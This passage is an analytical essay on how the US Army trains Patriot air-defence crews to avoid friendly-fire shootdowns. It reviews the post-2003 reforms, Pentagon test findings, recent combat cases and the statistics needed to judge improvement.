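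Evaluators should score the first battle after a break separately. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and Tatel warns that studies underestimate forgetting when they average the first attempt with later ones. He gives the example of resuscitation, in which the quality of early chest compressions may determine whether the patient survives. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft in its first simulated battle and performs perfectly in the next two has recovered its skill quickly, but in a real battle it would have had only the first attempt.

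A stricter schedule also needs consequences, such as Israel's rule that an officer who fails comes off alert duty. Such a rule would be hard on an American battalion that is already short of crews, but without it the commander would know that a crew had lost its skill and still have that crew on duty.

### Longer postings and fixed crews

Keeping people at the console for longer would reduce turnover and give a battalion more use from each soldier it trained. In a 1992 study of Patriot operators by Orvis and colleagues, the experience of the operator and of the unit affected performance more consistently than anything except aptitude.

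The benefit of longer postings depends on what soldiers do with the extra time. A third year of quiet shifts may add little to their ability to intervene, just as experience did not protect the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested. Longer postings could also increase burnout if they meant more deployments, or harm the careers of officers who need other assignments for promotion. Longer postings would work best alongside regular simulated battles and a career path that rewards staying at the console.

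Fixed crews address a different problem. Two experienced operators who have never worked together may not know how the other reports doubt or what the other's silence means. Hawley and Mares describe highly skilled teams as "workload sponges", because the members share tasks so well that the team's workload is less than the sum of their individual workloads. Such teams also change roles as the situation changes, which takes time to learn.

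However, a fixed crew is hard to maintain. If one member is ill, the battalion must either stand down the whole crew or bring in a substitute. A fixed crew may also develop bad habits that nobody from outside challenges, and if all its members are new, they have no experienced partner to learn from. With 14 battalions covering worldwide commitments, commanders can't be expected to keep every crew intact.

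Training people to work with any partner may be more practical than keeping crews together. As evidence, Hawley and Mares cite a 1995 study of Army aviation by Grubb and colleagues, in which crew coordination training worked as well as keeping the same aircrews together, which the Army calls "battle rostering". Such training could work for Patriot by teaching all operators the same way to divide tasks and voice doubts. If every assistant in a battalion learned to read out a suspicious track's speed and say "this does not fit", a new tactical control officer would recognise the warning on their first shift together.

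Hawley and Mares claimed only that strong individual training combined with teamwork training "appears to compensate somewhat" for the loss of a fixed crew. The aviation result does not show whether a fixed crew would do better than a mixed crew if both had the training. Aircrews fly regularly and soon see the results of poor coordination, while a Patriot crew may wait months for a situation that tests its coordination. Teamwork skills can also fade, so crews would need refresher training in them.

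Patriot battalions could collect the missing evidence during their normal certifications. After Table VIII, they could choose crews at random to fight a new air battle three, six or twelve months later, with false labels and standard scoring. They would record how many simulated battles each crew had fought in the meantime and whether any members had changed. Lower scores in crews that had stayed together would show how much their members had forgotten, and a larger drop in crews with new members would suggest how much turnover had added. If the battalions also gave half of the crews coordination training, they could see whether it reduced the drop in scores when members changed.

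## Operational tests and combat since the reforms

Outsiders have no repeated scores for individual crews, so they have to judge the reforms that followed the 2003 shootdowns by the Pentagon's tests of new air defence software and by later wars. The tests are better evidence about training than combat is, because friendly-fire shootdowns are rare and the Army changed its software and firing rules along with its training. Pentagon evaluators still found the training inadequate in 2017.

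### What the Army changed

Hawley gave the fullest public account of the reforms in January 2017. He thought perhaps the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong. Trainers added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions in the chain of command.

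Most of the training changes were additions to older courses. Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training at school or in units, and that people still left the console before they became truly proficient. The table compares the main proposals with the public record.

| Reform urged after 2003 | What the Army did | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teach crews to question the system | Taught trainees how to check a classification | Hawley's account; soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that training stressed automation bias |
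| Train with confusing scenarios and unbriefed surprises | Added incidents like those of 2003 | Hawley's account; Graves and colleagues saw only one or two real decisions a day at certification events |
| Make training longer | No substantial change by 2017 | Hawley's account |
| Rebuild training around expertise | Not adopted by 2017; the Army Research Institute later distributed a decision trainer | Hawley's account; no public figures on use of the trainer |
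| Keep people at the console longer | Not adopted by 2017 | Hawley's account |
| Teach crew coordination | No clear evidence of adoption | Drzymala and colleagues were still proposing it in 2019 |
| Give officers deeper knowledge of the system | Created the Top Gun course | Fort Sill's course description; no public results from air battles |
| Give people more control over firing | Added oversight above the battery | Hawley's account |

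The Army mostly adopted the reforms that fitted into its existing courses. Longer training and postings would have required more instructors and changes to soldiers' careers. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced both the experience and the training of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, so part of the task was to restore both.

Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not seen before or explicitly trained for. Hawley and Mares had warned of this risk in 2007.

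But Hawley doesn't name the tests, count the errors or report how often crews caught one. He is well informed, but he has a stake in the argument because he had spent years recommending the reforms that the Army did not adopt. It therefore matters whether anyone more independent reached the same conclusion.

### Four software versions, one finding

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E, reports to Congress each year on how new equipment performs in soldiers' hands. The office approves the Army's test plans and publishes its own assessment. It judged Patriot training inadequate in tests of four successive software versions:

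| Software version | When the Army tested it | Published finding on training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-Deployment Build 6 | 2006 | Inadequate for complex engagements |
| Build 6.5 | Between the tests of Builds 6 and 7 | Inadequate for complex engagements |
| Build 7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Inadequate, and made worse by the loss of experienced operators |
| Build 8 | October 2016 to November 2017 | Inadequate, with "long-standing shortfalls" continuing |

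The Build 6 test followed the poor preparation that Hawley's team observed in 2005 and 2006. DOT&E reported in 2013 that many experienced operators had left the Build 7 test unit for deploying units before the test began, leaving many novices and a wide spread of ability. The test may therefore have made Patriot crews in general look worse than they were, and DOT&E asked the Army to use test units with a more typical mix of skill. The transfers also show that the demand for deployments can leave units at home with fewer experienced operators.

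DOT&E repeated the finding in its report for 2014. In another report before the Build 8 test, it warned that Build 7's problems, including training, could harm the next version's performance if the Army did not correct them. Both reports restate the result of the 2012–13 test, so they add no new evidence about crews. The Build 8 test provided new evidence, and DOT&E again found that training "remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements".

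In the same Build 8 test, Patriot hit all five of its live targets: three short-range ballistic missiles, one medium-range ballistic missile and one cruise missile. The two results are compatible because every target was hostile, so a crew that trusted the display completely could have had a perfect score. A live test of this kind measures whether the system can hit a missile. It includes no friendly aircraft, so it doesn't test whether the crew would hold fire on one.

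Several recommendations still open after the Build 8 test would have made the tests harder in this respect. DOT&E wanted Patriot to take part in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. It wanted unannounced target launches at any point in a long window, which would bring the tests closer to the unbriefed surprises that the Defense Science Board had recommended. It also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check the Army's simulations. Patriot's computer had mistaken the Tornado for such a missile fourteen years earlier. All three requests, and one for better training, were already open in 2013.

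In its final public summary of the Build 8 test, DOT&E reported new problems with how well the system suited its operators. Overall, Build 8 was as good as Build 7 or better, and the test data supported the decision to field it, although the old training problems remained. Hawley calls this pattern an "irreversible waterfall" because the most thorough tests come so late in development that there is rarely time or money to go back and fix problems.

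DOT&E's finding carries more weight than Hawley's because the office does not run Army training and reached the same conclusion over more than a decade. But it isn't entirely independent of his work, since his team evaluated human performance in the Build 6 test. It is also hard to interpret because the public reports do not define a "complex" engagement or give any scores, and DOT&E put many details in classified reports. Crews may have misidentified friendly aircraft, missed missiles, or been too slow when many targets arrived together. They may even have improved between 2006 and 2017 without reaching the required standard.

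Bad procedures can also look like bad training. In the Build 7 test, the crews' procedures for some threats made the system perform worse because the Army had not examined the procedures thoroughly beforehand. A crew that followed them exactly would still have done badly, and more practice would not have helped.

### Tests of the new command network

Less public information is available on Patriot crews after 2018. DOT&E's Patriot entry for 2019 deals with cybersecurity. The Army section of its latest annual report, from March 2026, has no separate entry for Patriot, though it includes the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), the new command network.

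Soldiers tested IBCS between July and September 2020. Army officers told Breaking Defense that crews had spent three weeks in simulations with "literally hundreds of threats" to sort out and defeat in very short periods. One of the officers, Colonel Tony Behrens, said the crews had shown they could handle it. The Army's account gives a rough number of threats, but not the number of friendly aircraft among them or the number of mistakes. DOT&E publicly reported early signs that the system was more reliable and stable than in 2016 and put its full assessment in a classified report.

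The Army split the next test in two because of known software faults, according to DOT&E's 2022 entry on the programme, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. Testers found more faults in the first phase, and the developers changed the software before the second. Only the second phase counted towards the assessment of how well the system defended against attack.

That test finished in October 2022. In its entry for 2023, DOT&E reported that it had assessed soldiers' ability to operate the system and the adequacy of their training. The results are in a classified report from March 2023. A year later, DOT&E had not changed its evaluation, and the Army still had to complete and demonstrate the corrections that the report recommended.

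A follow-on test began in June 2025 to inform decisions on sending the network to forces in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Problems with the simulated threats delayed the start, and some remained unsolved, so the evaluators planned to repeat part of the test in early 2026. They intended to classify the report on this test too.

On 2 October 2025, soldiers using IBCS shot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles with the first interceptor fired at each. The U.S. Army called this flight the culmination of the follow-on test, but DOT&E expected testing to continue into 2026. Like the Patriot flight tests, the flight shows that crews could use the network to hit hostile targets, but it doesn't show whether they would have recognised a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

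DOT&E wants better data on how operators cope and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys could help explain why a crew missed a false label, but evaluators would still need to count the false labels that crews caught.

### Ukraine's shortened course

In early 2023, the US Army trained the first Ukrainian Patriot soldiers at Fort Sill in about ten weeks, far less than the roughly eight months that Hawley and colleagues had estimated for an American control officer. The Ukrainians already had experience with other air defence systems. Within weeks of their return, Ukrainian and US officials said that a Patriot had shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile.

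This is reason to doubt that every crew needs years of preparation before it can fight. Norman's figure of 5,000 hours refers to practice in an activity as a whole, and an experienced air defender doesn't start from zero. But success against Russian missiles mainly shows what Hawley's team called routine expertise. To judge how well the crews protect friendly aircraft, researchers would need to know how many Ukrainian flights came within their range and how often the system mislabelled one.

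Ukraine lost an F-16 in August 2024 during a large Russian attack. A Ukrainian member of parliament alleged that a Patriot had hit it, but without an official finding, the loss is best treated as unexplained.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack in early March 2026 (AP, *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets During Iranian Attacks*, 2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

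Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes the command's statement more fully. The statement describes simultaneous attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, so Kuwaiti forces had to distinguish friendly jets from hostile jets and missiles. However, it does not name the weapon used, and "air defenses" can include fighter aircraft as well as missile batteries. Three months later, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still called the shootdown a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident.

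The case therefore can't be counted as a Patriot shootdown, or even a confirmed failure of a ground-based system. Central Command said the cause was under investigation and made no finding about the training of those who fired. Even if a Patriot battery was responsible, a Kuwaiti crew's mistake would be weak evidence about the US Army's reforms unless investigators also described how that crew was trained.

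The opposite kind of failure occurred in Kuwait at almost the same time. On 1 March, a jet-powered Iranian drone got past the defences at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026), which reports an Army investigation's findings. The headline of Arab News' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) gives the Army's conclusion about its own conduct. The drone's evasion of the defences could mean that a crew overlooked it or that the sensors never showed it.

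A count of friendly-fire losses leaves out failures like this one, and a force could reduce that count to zero by firing less often.

### What two shootdowns in eleven engagements can show

Hawley writes that two of Patriot's eleven ballistic missile engagements in 2003 were friendly-fire shootdowns. The term "ballistic missile" is slightly inaccurate, because the computer had classified one of the two aircraft, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, so Hawley's eleven are probably those nine plus the two friendly aircraft.

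Two out of eleven is 18 percent, but a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. The standard 95 percent interval runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent. If the true rate were 2.3 percent, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of two or more shootdowns in eleven engagements, and if it were 52 percent, there would be the same chance of two or fewer.

A clean record later on would also be weak evidence unless it was long. If each engagement has a probability *p* of hitting a friendly aircraft, the chance of *n* engagements without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. (This is a one-sided limit, while the interval above has two sides.)

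| Later engagements, none of a friendly aircraft | Highest plausible rate, about 3/*n* |
|---|---|
| 11 | 27% |
| 37 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After eleven clean engagements, the rate could still be higher than the 18 percent seen in 2003. It would take 37 clean engagements for the difference to meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Together with the eleven from 2003, that would make 48 engagements, with both shootdowns among the first eleven. If the rate had not changed, the chance of that would be (11 × 10) / (48 × 47), or 4.9 percent.

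Even this calculation is too generous to the reforms, because it treats engagements as independent. When a battery fires at ten missiles in one night, the same crew and the same faults affect every engagement, so the ten are not separate tests. Likewise, the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait may have resulted from a single mistake.

Using 2003 as the baseline also biases the comparison. The Army reformed its training because 2003 had gone badly, and a run of bad luck tends to be followed by results closer to the average, with or without reforms. Patriot crews had no friendly-fire shootdowns in the 1991 war, before the reforms, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls. He thinks this clean record made the Army complacent.

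Hawley writes that specialists in human performance are very good at predicting what kinds of error an automated system will produce, but very weak at predicting when those errors will happen or how many there will be. Another mistaken shootdown would therefore not show that the reforms had achieved nothing, and his prediction could still hold after several years without one.

### Counting friendly flights

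The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. In this invented example, two wars are equally dangerous for friendly pilots:

| | Few enemy missiles | Many enemy missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights within a battery's reach | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 2 | 2 |
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 198 |
| Share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft | 18% | 1% |
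| Shootdowns per 10,000 friendly flights | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For judging crews, the number of friendly aircraft exposed to the system is a better denominator than the number of engagements. Crews in the second war look eighteen times better per engagement, but a pilot faced the same risk in both wars, and the only difference was the number of missiles the enemy launched.

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 2003 campaign, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. With so few events, the 95 percent interval is again wide, from about one in 5,700 to one in 170,000. A later force would need about 142,000 comparable sorties without a shootdown to show a statistically significant improvement by the same method as before.

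Total sorties are still a rough measure, because many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot battery. A better count would include only flights within range of a battery that was ready to fire, and would record how long each aircraft stayed there and whether its transponder was working. A jet that crosses the edge of the coverage while answering every interrogation is in much less danger than one that descends towards the radar with a failed transponder.

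To judge the crews themselves, analysts would also need to know how many friendly aircraft the system labelled as threats and what the crew did about each one. Holding fire on 95 of 100 mislabelled aircraft after the reforms, compared with 80 of 100 before, would be evidence of better judgement, provided the cases were equally hard and crews still engaged real missiles in time. The Army may have such data in its recordings of exercises and deployments, but it has not published figures that would allow the comparison.

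### New rules and software

If friendly-fire shootdowns did become rarer, training would be only one possible reason. According to Hawley, after the F/A-18 shootdown the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The change may have taken time to reach every battery, since Riggs reported that Echo Battery still had authority to fire the following day. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that campaign, so it offers no evidence about crews' judgement under the new rule.

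Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. They protect friendly aircraft because a crew that believes a false label can't fire on it without permission. But Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Patriot crews did engage Iranian ballistic missiles at Al Udeid in June 2025, so commanders must have found a way to authorise shots quickly enough. It is not clear from public accounts how much freedom they gave the crews.

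The software also changed. Build 8 was meant to reduce false tracks and identify aircraft better, including in the encrypted Mode 5. If these changes worked, crews now face fewer errors of the kind they failed to catch in 2003.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much these changes could achieve without better training. The expected number of friendly aircraft shot down is the number that the system labels as threats while the battery is free to fire, multiplied by the crew's chance of missing the error.

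| | Before | After, same crews | After, worse crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights within reach | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Labelled as a threat | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Labelled as a threat while the battery is free to fire | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the crew misses the error | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Expected shootdowns | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the new software and rules, mistaken shootdowns fall by 90 percent although the crews are no better at catching errors. If the crews become twice as likely to miss an error, mistaken shootdowns still fall by 80 percent, and the chance of a war with none is about two in three. The crews' weakness would show only when commanders loosened the rules, for example because missiles were arriving too fast for anyone to ask permission.

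To isolate the effect of training, the Army would have to compare crews who used the same software under the same rules but had trained differently. It could make this comparison in its operational tests.
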